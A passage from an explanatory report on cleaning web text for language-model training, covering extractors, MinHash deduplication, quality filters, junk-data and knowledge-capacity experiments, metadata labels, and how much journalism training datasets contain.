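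A difference of about one percentage point is weak evidence. The MinerU-HTML model scored higher than the Trafilatura model in 14 of the 15 tests during training, but its average fell from 50.43% to 49.61% between two successive tests and then rose to 50.64%. We also can't infer much about boilerplate from the gain, because MinerU-HTML's documents were on average 16% longer than Trafilatura's, and MinerU-HTML is better at preserving tables, code and formulas. If the improvement is real, much of it may come from keeping content that Trafilatura deletes.

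*Dripper* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) almost certainly reports the same experiment again, so the two papers should count as one result. It comes from the same laboratory in Shanghai and describes two matched datasets of about 63 billion tokens each, one extracted with Trafilatura and the other with a 0.6-billion-parameter model that works in almost the same way as the earlier study's. The averages are also 50.82% and 49.74%, and the scores for general knowledge, reasoning and reading match the earlier ones to the second decimal place.

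A cruder comparison produced a larger effect. In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, a company preprint, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025) trained models with a billion parameters on text from the extractors jusText, Trafilatura and Resiliparse, and on the plain text that Common Crawl publishes, which keeps much more of the menus and notices. The three extractors led to average scores of 44.74%, 44.29% and 44.02%, respectively, and Common Crawl's text led to 40.57%. Using any of these extractors therefore raised the average by more than three points, while the choice among them changed it by less than one. Part of the reason may be that junk text uses up some of a model's capacity to store information.

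Li and colleagues, from Apple, Stanford and the University of Washington, also found that none of the three extractors consistently did best on general tests. But the extractors led to very different datasets, even though the researchers started with the same crawled pages and applied the same filters after extraction. Only 39% of the pages that survived with at least one extractor survived with more than one.

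The likely reason is that filters score only the extracted text. If one extractor leaves a menu in the bridge report and another cuts half its paragraphs, the quality scores will differ, and one version may fall below the threshold. This can affect whole sites. For 26.7% of the domains with at least 50 surviving pages, one extractor accounted for 60% or more of those pages. A county newspaper could therefore be well represented in one public dataset and nearly absent from another, even though both came from the same crawl.

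Combining pages from all three extractors, with somewhat looser quality thresholds for two of them, produced 71% more tokens than Resiliparse alone, without lowering scores on general tests. Some of the extra text was copies, which a further round of deduplication reduced by 7 to 8% in the combinations where the researchers tried it.

Pages with tables and computer code showed larger differences. For tables, the researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on a mixture with a fifth of its text from pages with data tables, then tested them with questions about tables. For code, they continued training an existing model on a mixture with a quarter of its text from pages with code, then tested it on programming problems.

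| Extractor | Tokens left after filtering (billions) | Table questions (%) | Programming problems (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resiliparse | 193 | 11.9 | 25.0 |
| Trafilatura | 135 | 3.7 | 24.0 |
| jusText | 124 | 1.6 | 21.4 |
| No added pages of that kind | – | 1.1 | 22.5 |

jusText usually deletes tables and often deletes code, because neither contains many stopwords. A programming tutorial then reaches the model as explanations of examples that are no longer there, and adding such pages left the model slightly worse at programming than leaving them out. Trafilatura keeps tables but sometimes loses what is in the cells. If the bridge report gave the builders' bids in a table, the extractor could decide whether a model had any chance to learn them, and a general test would not reveal the loss.

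### Why deduplication removes notices and not teasers

Deduplication runs after extraction and can catch repeated notices that extraction missed. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee et al., 2021) made the problem of repeated text left after cleaning well known. The paper reported a 61-word passage that appeared more than 60,000 times in C4, a popular dataset made from Common Crawl. C4's makers had already deleted repeated runs of three sentences, but that step missed this passage because it was a single sentence.

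Removing exact copies of whole documents is simple. A hash function turns each document into a short code, identical documents get identical codes, and the software keeps one of each. Near copies need a measure of similarity. A common one takes the set of all overlapping five-word sequences in each document and divides the number of sequences that two documents share by the number that occur in either:

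J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take too long, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. A hash function assigns an effectively random number to every five-word sequence, and the software records only the smallest number in each document. The probability that two documents have the same smallest number is exactly J, the fraction of their combined distinct sequences that appears in both. Repeating this with many hash functions produces a short list of numbers for each document, and the share of numbers that match between two lists estimates J. Developers typically treat documents as near copies when J is around three quarters or more.

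Suppose the newspaper publishes another 80-word teaser, about a school, and both teasers are followed by the 38-word prompt. Without headlines, each document has 118 words and so 114 five-word sequences. They share the 34 sequences inside the prompt, so J = 34 ÷ (114 + 114 − 34), or about 0.18. The software correctly treats them as different documents and keeps both.

Removing the prompt requires a method that compares parts of documents. One option is to delete repeated paragraphs, as Dolma's builders did, which would leave the prompt only on the first page where it appears. Another is to cut long repeated passages, but this prompt has about 200 characters, so it would fall below Olmo 3's 500-byte minimum unless it were part of a longer repeated block. When Gowtham and colleagues removed repeated passages as well as exact and near copies of documents, their models' average score rose from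 48.20% to 49.15%, a difference small enough to be chance.

None of these methods removes the teaser, because its 80 words occur on no other page. Deduplication can fail to remove it even when the complete article is in the same dataset. If one month's crawl saved all 1,000 words of the bridge report and another month's saved only the teaser, the two versions share only the teaser's 76 sequences out of 996, so J is below 0.08. A search for repeated passages of 500 bytes would also narrowly miss the teaser, which has about 440 characters. Sometimes a teaser does appear on more than one page, since newspapers that buy the same agency report may publish the same teaser, and a site may repeat an article's opening lines on its front page.

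### Which filters catch a teaser

Many pipelines, including those in *AICC* and *Dripper*, filter the extracted text with rules that DeepMind published with its Gopher model in 2021. Here is how common filters would treat the bridge teaser and some variants.

| Filter | The 80-word bridge teaser | A teaser it would drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gopher's minimum of 50 words | Passes | One with only 40 words |
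| Gopher's limit of 30% of lines ending in an ellipsis | Passes, because it ends with a full stop | A headline and one paragraph that trails off in "..." |
| Limits on symbols and internal repetition | Passes | Almost none |
| A list of banned phrases | Passes if extraction removed the prompt | One whose prompt survived and matches the list |
| A quality classifier | Depends on the score | One that does not resemble the classifier's examples of good text |

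The first two rules accidentally remove the shortest and most carelessly cut teasers. They leave those that run to a few full sentences, which are the easiest to mistake for complete reports.

The best available figures on classifiers come from Wettig and colleagues, who labelled a dataset of 200 billion tokens that had already been extracted, filtered by rules and deduplicated. Their "Truncated" class, which covers pages that are cut off, paywalled or behind a login, made up 0.9% of the tokens. The share fell to 0.6% when they kept only the pages that scored highest on FineWeb-Edu, a classifier that rates educational value, and to 0.2% when they used DCLM-fasttext, another popular classifier.

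The 0.9% includes captions for videos and image galleries as well as news teasers, but it excludes pages that list the openings of several articles, which fall into a larger class of content listings. It is a share of tokens, and truncated pages tend to be short, so their share of pages is probably higher. A small model assigned the labels using only each page's address and extracted text. If extraction had removed the prompt from the bridge teaser, the model would probably have labeled it a news article.

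The falling shares do not show that the classifiers can recognise a missing ending, either. DCLM-fasttext also cut the share of news articles from 9.0% to 3.9% and of product pages from 11.5% to 2.8%. It favours text that resembles its examples of good answers and explanations, and neither a teaser for a county news report nor the full report has much in common with them.

### What strict cleaning costs

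An extractor that removes more boilerplate usually removes more of the article too. Foley measured this with short phrases from each page, some that a correct extraction had to keep and some boilerplate that it had to remove.

| Extractor | Required phrases kept | Boilerplate phrases let in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resiliparse | 74.5% | 22.8% |
| Trafilatura | 69.5% | 6.6% |
| Goose3 | 49.5% | 2.4% |

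Goose3, the strictest of the three, let in the least boilerplate but lost half of the required phrases. This tradeoff doesn't always hold, since Foley's own extractor kept 75.6% of the required phrases and let in 9.6% of the boilerplate. But rules based on length and links first remove whatever least resembles a paragraph, such as a table of bids, a list of road closures, or a one-line correction. Without the correction, a model trained on other sites that give the wrong cost of the bridge gets no indication that the figure is wrong.

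Leftover boilerplate is also easier to fix than lost text. Later steps can still delete a menu that an extractor leaves in, because the menu repeats, but they work on the extracted text and can't restore a paragraph that the extractor removed. This favours a permissive extractor followed by thorough deduplication, and the training experiments fit that view. Resiliparse let in more than three times as much boilerplate as Trafilatura in Foley's test, yet models trained on its text did about as well on general tests and much better on tables.

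The setting makes little difference for teasers, because no extractor can recover text that the server never sent. The subscription prompt and the publisher's label for subscriber-only text both show that something is missing, but extractors are designed to delete the prompt, and they ignore the label when they reduce the page to plain text. Software could check for both before cleaning and attach a note such as "opening lines only" to the document. The developer could then drop the teaser, give it less weight or train on it with the note in place.

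## What junk text costs a model in stored facts

Cleaning always leaves some worthless text in a training dataset. To measure the damage, a researcher has to count the facts a model has stored. This is hard with real web text because nobody knows how many facts it contains or how often each one appears. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by using invented facts.

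### Counting facts in bits

"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws" uses generated biographies of up to 20 million people who don't exist. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. The software picks all of these at random except the place of work, which depends on the employer. A model can't work out random facts from anything else it knows, so it has to store them.

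The information in a biography is the number of bits, or yes-or-no answers, needed to single it out from all the possible ones. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and two pronouns. Leaving out the name, each biography therefore contains

log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 47.6 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on nothing but these biographies. From each model's penalties on the names and facts, they calculated how many bits it had learned, then divided by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it:

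capacity ratio = bits of knowledge learned ÷ number of parameters

With 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models at every size from 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter, however the researchers arranged the layers. None stored more than 2.3. With only 100 exposures, storage fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

In the main experiments, the wording nearly always changed from one exposure to the next. Models stored almost as many bits when the researchers used one fixed text about each person and repeated it 1,000 times. But the researchers had previously found that models trained this way can recite the text but answer almost no questions about it. Ten separately written reports on a new bridge should therefore teach a model more than ten copies of one report, so deduplication probably reduces what the model learns only slightly.

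Of two later papers, one suggests a higher estimate and the other a lower one. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter, measured on random data. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that a real language model has far less room for random facts than its parameter count suggests, because structured knowledge takes up most of its capacity. The comparisons between training conditions are therefore more useful than the absolute numbers.

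### The junk experiment

Allen-Zhu and Li next took an eighth of the training tokens from useful biographies and seven eighths from junk. The junk was biographies of 100 million other people, so many that each one appeared about once or never. It stood in for web trivia that no one will ask about, such as the serial number of a random product. The researchers trained for eight times as long so that the model still saw each useful fact 100 times. Any loss of stored facts therefore came from the junk.

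The loss was 20-fold. The table compares each condition with 100 exposures and no junk.

| Seven eighths of the tokens | Exposures to each useful fact | Capacity for useful facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unique junk | 100 | 20 times lower |
| Unique junk | 300 | 3 times lower |
| Unique junk | 600 | 1.5 times lower |
| Unique junk | 1,000 | 1.3 times lower |
| Highly repetitive junk (1,000 people) | 100 | Unchanged |
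| Unique junk, with a marker on useful text | 100 | 2 times lower |
| Unique junk, with a marker on useful text | 300 | Unchanged |

The row for 1,000 exposures overstates the recovery. A model trained without junk stores about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures, so the loss at equal exposure is about 2.6-fold.

With 100 exposures and no junk, a model with 1 billion parameters stores 1 billion bits, or about 21 million biographies at 47.6 bits each. Unique junk cuts that to about 1 million. Adding a marker at the start of each useful text raises the number with unique junk to about 10 million. Repetitive junk leaves it at 21 million. These estimates ignore names, assume that every stored bit belongs to a complete biography, and extend the results to a model twice as large as the largest ones in the main experiments.

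Allen-Zhu and Li describe the effect as slower learning of the useful facts, but they don't establish the mechanism. A likely explanation is that the model can't predict the facts in each new junk biography from anything it has learned, so training keeps adjusting the weights to fit facts that never reappear. Repetitive junk soon becomes predictable and then causes almost no further adjustment. The marker probably helps because the useful and junk biographies look alike, and the model can't otherwise distinguish them. The model learns from training alone that text after the marker is worth storing.

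### Repeated notices and endless trivia

A cookie notice that appears on a million pages resembles the repetitive junk. Lists of serial numbers and spam that software writes anew for every page resemble the unique junk. If the result carries over to the web, the notice barely reduces a model's capacity for useful facts, while the spam and serial numbers could reduce it a great deal.

This is an inference, since Allen-Zhu and Li did not train on menus or spam. The contrast on the web is probably weaker than in their experiment. Boilerplate comes in thousands of versions, and two biographies look much more alike than a page of serial numbers and a news report do, so a model may be able to tell junk from useful text without a marker.

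The inference matters for cleaning because deduplication removes the less harmful kind of junk and leaves the unique kind to quality filters.

Repeated boilerplate still reduces a model's exposure to facts when the developer can train on only a fixed number of tokens. If menus take up seven eighths of those tokens, a fact that would have had 100 exposures gets about 12. This may partly explain why Gowtham and colleagues' models did worse when trained on Common Crawl's own plain text, which contains leftover menus.

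*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses "junk" in another sense, to mean short, popular Twitter posts. The researchers continued training four finished models on these posts, on long posts that nobody had liked or shared, or on mixtures of the two. As the share of popular posts rose from none to all, one model's score on science questions answered with step-by-step reasoning fell from 72.1% to 57.2%, and the model increasingly skipped steps. Viral posts are not boilerplate, and the researchers limit their finding to Twitter data, so the study provides little evidence about leftover menus or stored facts.

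### When unfiltered text wins

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) concluded that with enough computing power, "the best data filter is no data filter," which seems to contradict the junk experiment. They drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. Three each used a single rule, which was to keep only English pages, remove repetitive pages, or remove pages with too few common English words. The other two used the full sets of rules behind the well-known datasets RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline, which kept 13% and 2.1% of the tokens respectively. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, going over the same text many times.

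Mohri and colleagues measured loss, the average penalty per token, on text from three cleaner datasets. At 15 million parameters, the unfiltered sample looked unlikely ever to catch up with four of the five filtered versions. At 330 million parameters and above, it beat all five after enough training. DCLM-Baseline had only about 14 million tokens left to learn from, which may have put it at a disadvantage, but the unfiltered sample still had lower loss when they repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline.

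"Unfiltered" here refers to how pages were chosen. The extractor Resiliparse had already removed much of the boilerplate from them. The experiment tested whether to discard whole pages, so it doesn't show that leaving every menu in place is harmless.

Mohri and colleagues also added junk on purpose. They first tried random strings built from 10,000 invented words, which hurt small models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. They also tried real web pages with the words in random order. Models with 330 million parameters, trained on about 11 billion tokens, did better with the shuffled pages than without them, except when the shuffled text outweighed the original sample eight to one, but the model trained on that mix was still improving when training stopped. A shuffled page about France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, so a large enough model can learn something from it.

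Larger samples need much more training before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text. When the filtering followed RefinedWeb's rules, a 1-billion-parameter model reached that point after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three over a sample of 2 billion tokens and ten over one of 10 billion. The researchers trained models of up to 7 billion parameters to estimate how the required training grows with sample size. For a collection of 240 trillion tokens, they project that the unfiltered version would give better results at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. They expect filtering to remain important while computing power is scarce.

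They also make an exception for false text that looks like good text. A model of any size will learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if it reads this often enough. To find out how common such text is, they searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects, including astronomy and world religions, and had another model classify the matches. In every subject, pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by more than ten to one. But exam questions concern settled facts that many sites repeat, so this result is weak evidence about local news, where one careless rewrite may be half of everything online about an event.

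### Compute, model size and rare facts

Differences in training length explain part of the conflict. Allen-Zhu and Li's 20-fold loss occurred at 100 exposures and had mostly disappeared by 1,000. Mohri and colleagues trained their models until the results stopped improving or the computing budget ran out, which gave the models many chances to recover. They regard the earlier result as consistent with their finding that junk hurts models that are too small. The junk also differed, since Allen-Zhu and Li's contained nothing that could help on the test, whereas the pages that web filters reject contain plenty of ordinary language and some facts.

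More training does not always help, however. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed synthetic biographies with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value. Even this good text crowded out the biographies. When biographies made up 20% of the tokens, a 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of them, even after training on each about 3,000 times. A 410-million-parameter model, trained on a larger set of biographies, got almost nothing right when their share was 30% or lower and about 80% right when it was 40%.

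Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack. Its capacity is limited, so it stores whatever reduces the average penalty most per bit. A common turn of phrase helps on millions of pages, while a fact about one person helps only when that person comes up. Below some frequency, the fact isn't worth the space. This may explain why extra training helped so much less than in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, since good web text, unlike trivia that appears once, always gives a small model something better to store.

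In this theory, the minimum frequency f falls as the model's size M grows:

f ∝ 1 ÷ M^(α + 1)

Here α describes how quickly loss on web text falls as models get larger. In the experiments, the whole exponent was about 1.15, so a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer. The threshold can be sharp. One 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from a set of 1.28 million biographies. When the researchers discarded 44% of the set and showed the model the rest more often, it answered nearly 40% of the questions about the full set. When they discarded only 37.5%, its accuracy was almost zero.

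The two sides also measured different things. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are ordinary words. Suppose rare facts account for one token in 10,000, and junk causes a model to lose all of them, raising the penalty on each from 0 to 7. The average loss rises by only 0.0007, which would be negligible next to 3.37, the best loss in Mohri and colleagues' main comparison. For this reason, Allen-Zhu and Li measure knowledge by adding up the penalties on the facts alone instead of using average loss. A model can therefore get better at predicting web text in general while losing specific facts, such as the cost of the bridge.

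Evidence from real models also suggests that size limits how many obscure facts they can store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, which explained 91% of the variation. Newer models did not score detectably higher than older ones of the same size. If better cleaning had freed a lot of capacity for obscure facts, scores would probably have improved over time. But developers have changed much else, including how much code and mathematics they train on, so the lack of improvement is only weak evidence that cleaning has made little difference.

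The amount of junk may not matter much for a fact that appeared in one local newspaper. The fact would appear in training only a handful of times, far fewer than the 100 exposures at which Allen-Zhu and Li measured the damage, and a model may fail to store it even from a clean dataset.

### Putting the source into the text

For a practical version of their marker, Allen-Zhu and Li proposed putting the website's name, such as wikipedia.org, at the start of every document. Most web datasets already record each page's address, so this takes almost no extra work.

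Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested labeling documents by source on real web text. For the first 90% of training, each document began with its site's name, which the model was not trained to predict. The last 10% used plain documents so that the model would also work without names. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests. Ordinary training averaged 55.7% with the same number of tokens and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7%.

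Scrambled codes worked about as well as real site names, which suggests that the names help mainly by showing the model which documents belong together. The model also needed to finish training on plain documents, without site names. A model that skipped this step scored 28.8% on one science test when the questions came without a site name, compared with 44.1% for the model that included it and 42.7% for ordinary training. Average loss on new text didn't improve.

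Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and got no improvement from Gao and colleagues' method, possibly because they used a different dataset and different test software. Adding full web addresses to documents, and mixing in some plain documents throughout training, raised the average score from 46.7% to 47.8% when each test question followed five worked examples, but by only 0.2 points without the examples. Labels for topic or quality didn't help, and adding them to the addresses cancelled the benefit.

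Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, offer an explanation for the role of the examples. They trained models on strings generated by artificial grammars, with or without labels that identified the grammar. At test time, every model had to continue a string without a label. Given five tokens to start from, the model trained without labels produced a correct string 81% of the time, and the one trained with the most detailed labels never did. With 25 tokens, the two were about equal, at 82% and 83%. A model that always gets a label during training apparently doesn't learn to recognise the source from a few words. This is a drawback for a chatbot, since many people ask short questions.

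*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from Jaggi's laboratory, found that detail matters. A two-digit quality score helped, but rounding it to one digit removed the benefit. The site's name alone gave about half the gain of the full address. Full addresses also made training look more successful than it was, because an address often contains words from the headline. A model given "county-approves-bridge" can copy the next few words instead of predicting them.

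Developers have begun to use such labels anyway. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model trained on examples that each begin with a line giving their type, language, domain and source. For news, *MAPLE* (2026) reports a "modest but consistent benefit" from keeping web addresses and countries in the training text, and attributes most of it to the web address, which often reveals the outlet and the country.

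These gains are much smaller than the tenfold recovery in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment. This is unsurprising because their junk was indistinguishable from the useful text without a marker, while web pages usually contain some sign of their source. Gao's and Fan's teams also used general tests, which would miss most of any improvement in recalling rare facts. Their labels described a text's source, subject or quality, so the experiments don't show whether a note such as "opening lines only" would change what a model learns from a teaser.

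## Whether journalism is underrepresented, and what its absence costs

Publishers argue that AI companies rely heavily on journalism, while others worry that paywalls and crawler blocks keep it out of training data. Both can be right about the same dataset, because it can contain a lot of journalism and still lack much of what has been published.

### Underrepresented compared with what?

The simplest baseline is journalism's share of web pages. Another is its share of what people read, which gives a popular report more weight than a page nobody opens. One can also count distinct facts, so that forty copies of an agency report count once, or count only first-hand reporting by people who attended meetings, interviewed witnesses or obtained documents.

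In an invented example, 50 of the 1,000 web pages about a county are news. A training dataset includes 200 of these pages, 20 of them news. Most of the 20 are copies of a few agency reports, because the only newspaper that sends reporters to county meetings blocks the crawler. The last column divides news's share of the dataset by its share of the baseline, so a number above 1 means news is over-represented.

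| Baseline | News in the baseline | News in the dataset | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 2 |
| What people read | 30% of reading time | 10% of pages | 0.33 |
| Distinct facts | 200 of 400 (50%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0.4 |
| First-hand reports | 10 of 20 (50%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 0.2 |

News makes up twice as large a share of the dataset as it does of the web, but first-hand reporting makes up a fifth as large a share. The number of distinct facts matters most for what a model can learn, but pages are much easier to count.

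### What researchers have counted

Nearly all published figures are shares of pages or tokens, and the older ones are now mainly of historical interest. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a dataset made from an April 2019 web crawl, and found The New York Times, the Los Angeles Times and Al Jazeera among the 25 websites with the most tokens. But even C4's most common domain, a Google site for patents, made up less than 0.05% of the dataset, according to *What's In My Big Data?* (2023). The News/Media Alliance's *How the pervasive copying of expressive works* (2023) reports that half of C4's ten largest sites were news outlets, in which case those five would together have supplied less than 0.25%.

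The same white paper reports that the share of publisher content in popular curated datasets is between 5 and almost 100 times its share in Common Crawl. The analysis covers a sample of publications, and the Alliance, a publishers' trade group, commissioned it to argue that AI training infringes copyright. A large multiple can also leave a small share, since a newspaper that makes up 0.001% of a crawl could have its share multiplied by 100 and still supply only 0.1% of a dataset.

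A study by another publisher, Ziff Davis, found a larger share. Axios' *Ziff Davis study says AI firms rely on publisher data* (2024) reported that nearly 10% of the addresses in a replica of OpenWebText, the dataset behind OpenAI's GPT-2, came from 15 premium publishers. OpenAI built that dataset from pages that Reddit users linked to, so it was closer to a sample of what people read than of the whole web.

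More recent figures suggest that news is neither scarce nor dominant. In the cleaned crawl that Wettig and colleagues labelled, news articles made up 9.0% of tokens and personal blogs 22.9%. The news share fell to 6.7% when only the pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated most educational were kept. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) randomly sampled a billion tokens from a 2025 crawl and found the sample's mix of languages and subjects broadly similar to the web's, except that it had too little adult content and too much German.

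Open crawls compare well with a commercial archive by number of articles. Lazzaroni and colleagues counted 1.36 billion articles in Common Crawl's news archive, against 1.12 billion over the same ten years in Factiva, a subscription database. In English the figures were 507 million and 388 million. But the researchers deliberately kept duplicates, so copies may account for part of the lead. Common Crawl also finds articles through machine-readable feeds of new articles, so its archive favours outlets that publish them.

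None of these counts measures how many distinct facts or first-hand reports a dataset includes. Training models with and without the journalism tests more directly whether it matters.

### The data compliance gap

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, ran that experiment for websites that had opted out of AI crawling. They defined the data compliance gap as a difference between two test scores:

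gap = score after training on all data − score after training without opted-out sites

A positive gap means that leaving out the sites made the model worse.

Researchers started with FineWeb-Edu and checked each site's robots.txt file as of January 2025. If the file disallowed AI crawlers on their list, which included CCBot, OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, they dropped all of the site's documents, even those that Common Crawl had saved before the block. This removed 8% of the tokens. The sites that lost the most documents were mainly about news, science and technology, or health. News articles and science pages became a smaller share of the dataset and personal blogs a larger one, though the overall mix changed little.

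The researchers then trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on each version. For a third model, they also removed pages from 1,158 news publishers on a public list, about another 4% of the tokens. Every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so other pages took the place of any that were removed. The gap between the models therefore measures how much more useful the blocked pages were than their replacements.

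| Training data | Average on ten general tests | Questions from New York Times articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All sites | 42.5% | 28.9% |
| Without opted-out sites | 42.8% | 27.5% |
| Without opted-out sites or the 1,158 publishers | 42.6% | 27.3% |

On the general tests, the gap was −0.3 points, so the model did no worse without the opted-out sites. Removing the other news publishers also made almost no difference. These results are the best evidence against the claim that models are much worse without journalism.

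This evidence is weaker than the averages suggest, because some of the tests could hardly have detected a loss. CommonsenseQA has five answer options per question, so guessing scores 20%, and the three models scored between 20.2% and 20.8%. The small lead of the model trained without opted-out sites comes from WinoGrande, a set of two-option puzzles about what a word refers to. Without that test, the model trained on all sites leads by 41.4% to 41.1%. The tests cover school science, common sense and reading, with few questions about events a newspaper might have reported.

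Fan and colleagues also used Pinocchio, a benchmark that divides factual questions into types. The model trained without opted-out sites did noticeably worse on facts from tables and lists and on statements altered to mislead a model. The researchers suggest that science and medical sites supply much of the structured material and that newspaper articles help models resist false claims, but they did not test either explanation separately. Removing all the news publishers did not lower scores on political claims or on facts that change over time. The result for changing facts is not very surprising, because those questions came from edits to Wikipedia articles, where a model can also learn the answers.

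The questions from The New York Times test the effect of missing journalism more directly. The researchers had another model, DeepSeek-R1, write 1,000 four-option questions from Times articles, so guessing scores 25%. Excluding the opted-out sites from training lowered the score from 28.9% to 27.5%, which cut the model's margin over guessing by about a third, from 3.9 points to 2.5. But the difference is only 14 questions, and with 1,000 questions, chance alone could easily shift each score by 1.4 points.

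The small models had learned so little about these articles that losing access to some sites could hardly lower their scores. They were trained on 100 billion tokens, a small part of a dataset of several trillion, so even the model with access to all sites may have seen few of the articles in the test. DeepSeek-R1 answered 91.7% of the questions without seeing the articles, and GPT-4o answered 89.8%. These two models may have learned the facts in training, from the Times or from other sites, or they may have been better at ruling out wrong options. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that the 1.5-billion-parameter result is weak evidence of what a large model would lose.

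### Medical pages added late in training

In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues tested whether a developer could recover what was missing by adding blocked pages near the end of training. They continued training models built only on permitted sites, using the same kind of text plus blocked pages from one field. Medical pages gave the clearest improvement, though only in the longer runs.

| Test | Total training tokens | Permitted sites only | With blocked medical sites |
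| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions from biomedical research (PubMedQA) | 100 billion | 57.4% | 57.0% |
| Questions from biomedical research (PubMedQA) | 1.7 trillion | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| Claims about public health and science | 100 billion | 41.5% | 42.1% |
| Claims about public health and science | 1.7 trillion | 44.5% | 46.9% |

Adding blocked news sites to the training data did not raise scores on questions from Reuters articles or on the Times questions. After 1.7 trillion tokens, the Reuters score was 65.1% without those sites and 64.6% with them, and the Times score was 30.2% without them and 30.1% with them.

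The nine medical sites contained about 10 billion tokens and the ten news sites about 1 billion, so the results don't show that blocked medical pages are valuable and blocked news pages are not. The researchers mixed in each group in proportion to its natural share of a dataset of about 4.5 trillion tokens, so the final 100 billion tokens of training would have included roughly 220 million tokens from the medical sites and only 22 million from the news sites. The medical group also included popular health sites such as WebMD and Healthline, not just research papers, so the medical result is separate from the question of whether models can read subscription journals.

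### Does republication make up for the loss?

Fan and colleagues think removing news had little effect because smaller sites republish it and other sources contain the same facts. To check for copies, they searched both versions of the dataset for runs of 50 tokens that also appeared on three blocked websites.

| Blocked site | Documents with a match, all sites | Documents with a match, without opted-out sites |
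| --- | --- | --- |
| nytimes.com | 0.354% | 0.267% |
| medicalxpress.com | 0.702% | 0.637% |
| stackexchange.com | 0.539% | 0.348% |

After the researchers removed every document from nytimes.com, the share of documents containing a passage from the site was still three quarters of its original level. They inspected the remaining matches and found that many were republished Times content. For example, a personal site had reprinted a report on a quantum computing laboratory, and a British entertainment site had quoted a billionaire's article about nature conservation.

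Some matching text came from a source other than the blocked site. Medical Xpress republishes press releases and agency reports, so its text often appears on other sites that used the same source. Some matches for Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, were quotations from well-known works, including Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

The count shows that copying is common, but the argument that nothing is lost holds only if the copies also cover most of the facts, preserve the important details, and will keep appearing when publishers withdraw or close.

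The figures give the share of documents in the dataset that match something on nytimes.com, not the share of Times articles that have a copy elsewhere. If a thousand blogs reprint one famous article and nobody reprints the next thousand articles, the count is still a thousand matches. Sites probably copy stories about national politics, celebrities and major discoveries far more than stories about a county's decision on a bridge. If only one newspaper reported the engineers' objections to the bridge, and no one repeated them, the search would not detect that they were missing.

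A match also requires only 50 consecutive tokens, or about two sentences, so a blog that quotes the bridge's cost can count as a match even if it leaves out the objections. If the newspaper printed the wrong cost and corrected it the next day, a site that copied the report on the first day may never change it. With the newspaper's page missing from the dataset, the wrong figure could be the only one left. Fan and colleagues did not measure how often copies lose details or miss corrections. The drop on deliberately altered statements would fit a model that has learned a fact only roughly, though other explanations are possible.

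The copies that remain also come from an uneven selection of sites. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* reports that reputable outlets block AI crawlers much more often than unreliable ones do.

Deleting newspapers from an existing dataset also can't show what would happen if newspapers stopped reporting. The experiment removed the publishers' pages but left the blogs, encyclopedia articles and discussions written by people who had read them. If the county newspaper closes, there is no report to copy. The county might post its minutes and an engineer might blog about some of the same facts, but they would have to obtain the information themselves. Fan and colleagues' result supports only the narrower conclusion that a developer can leave out many publishers' pages today without much effect on general tests, partly because those publishers' reporting has already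 spread.

Researchers should be able to measure how far reporting spreads. Lazzaroni and colleagues suggest searching their news archive for exact phrases to trace how agency reports spread. A researcher could randomly sample original reports, including local ones, and count how many of their main facts appear on other sites. Paraphrases would need a separate search, because a phrase search finds only identical wording.

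### Larger models and smaller languages

A Norwegian project found a bigger effect with larger models. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) tested how much copyrighted books and newspapers improve a Norwegian model, at the request of Norway's culture ministry. The researchers had text that no crawl could supply, because the National Library holds digital copies of most books and newspapers published in Norwegian. Publishers also agreed to provide some material, including paywalled articles.

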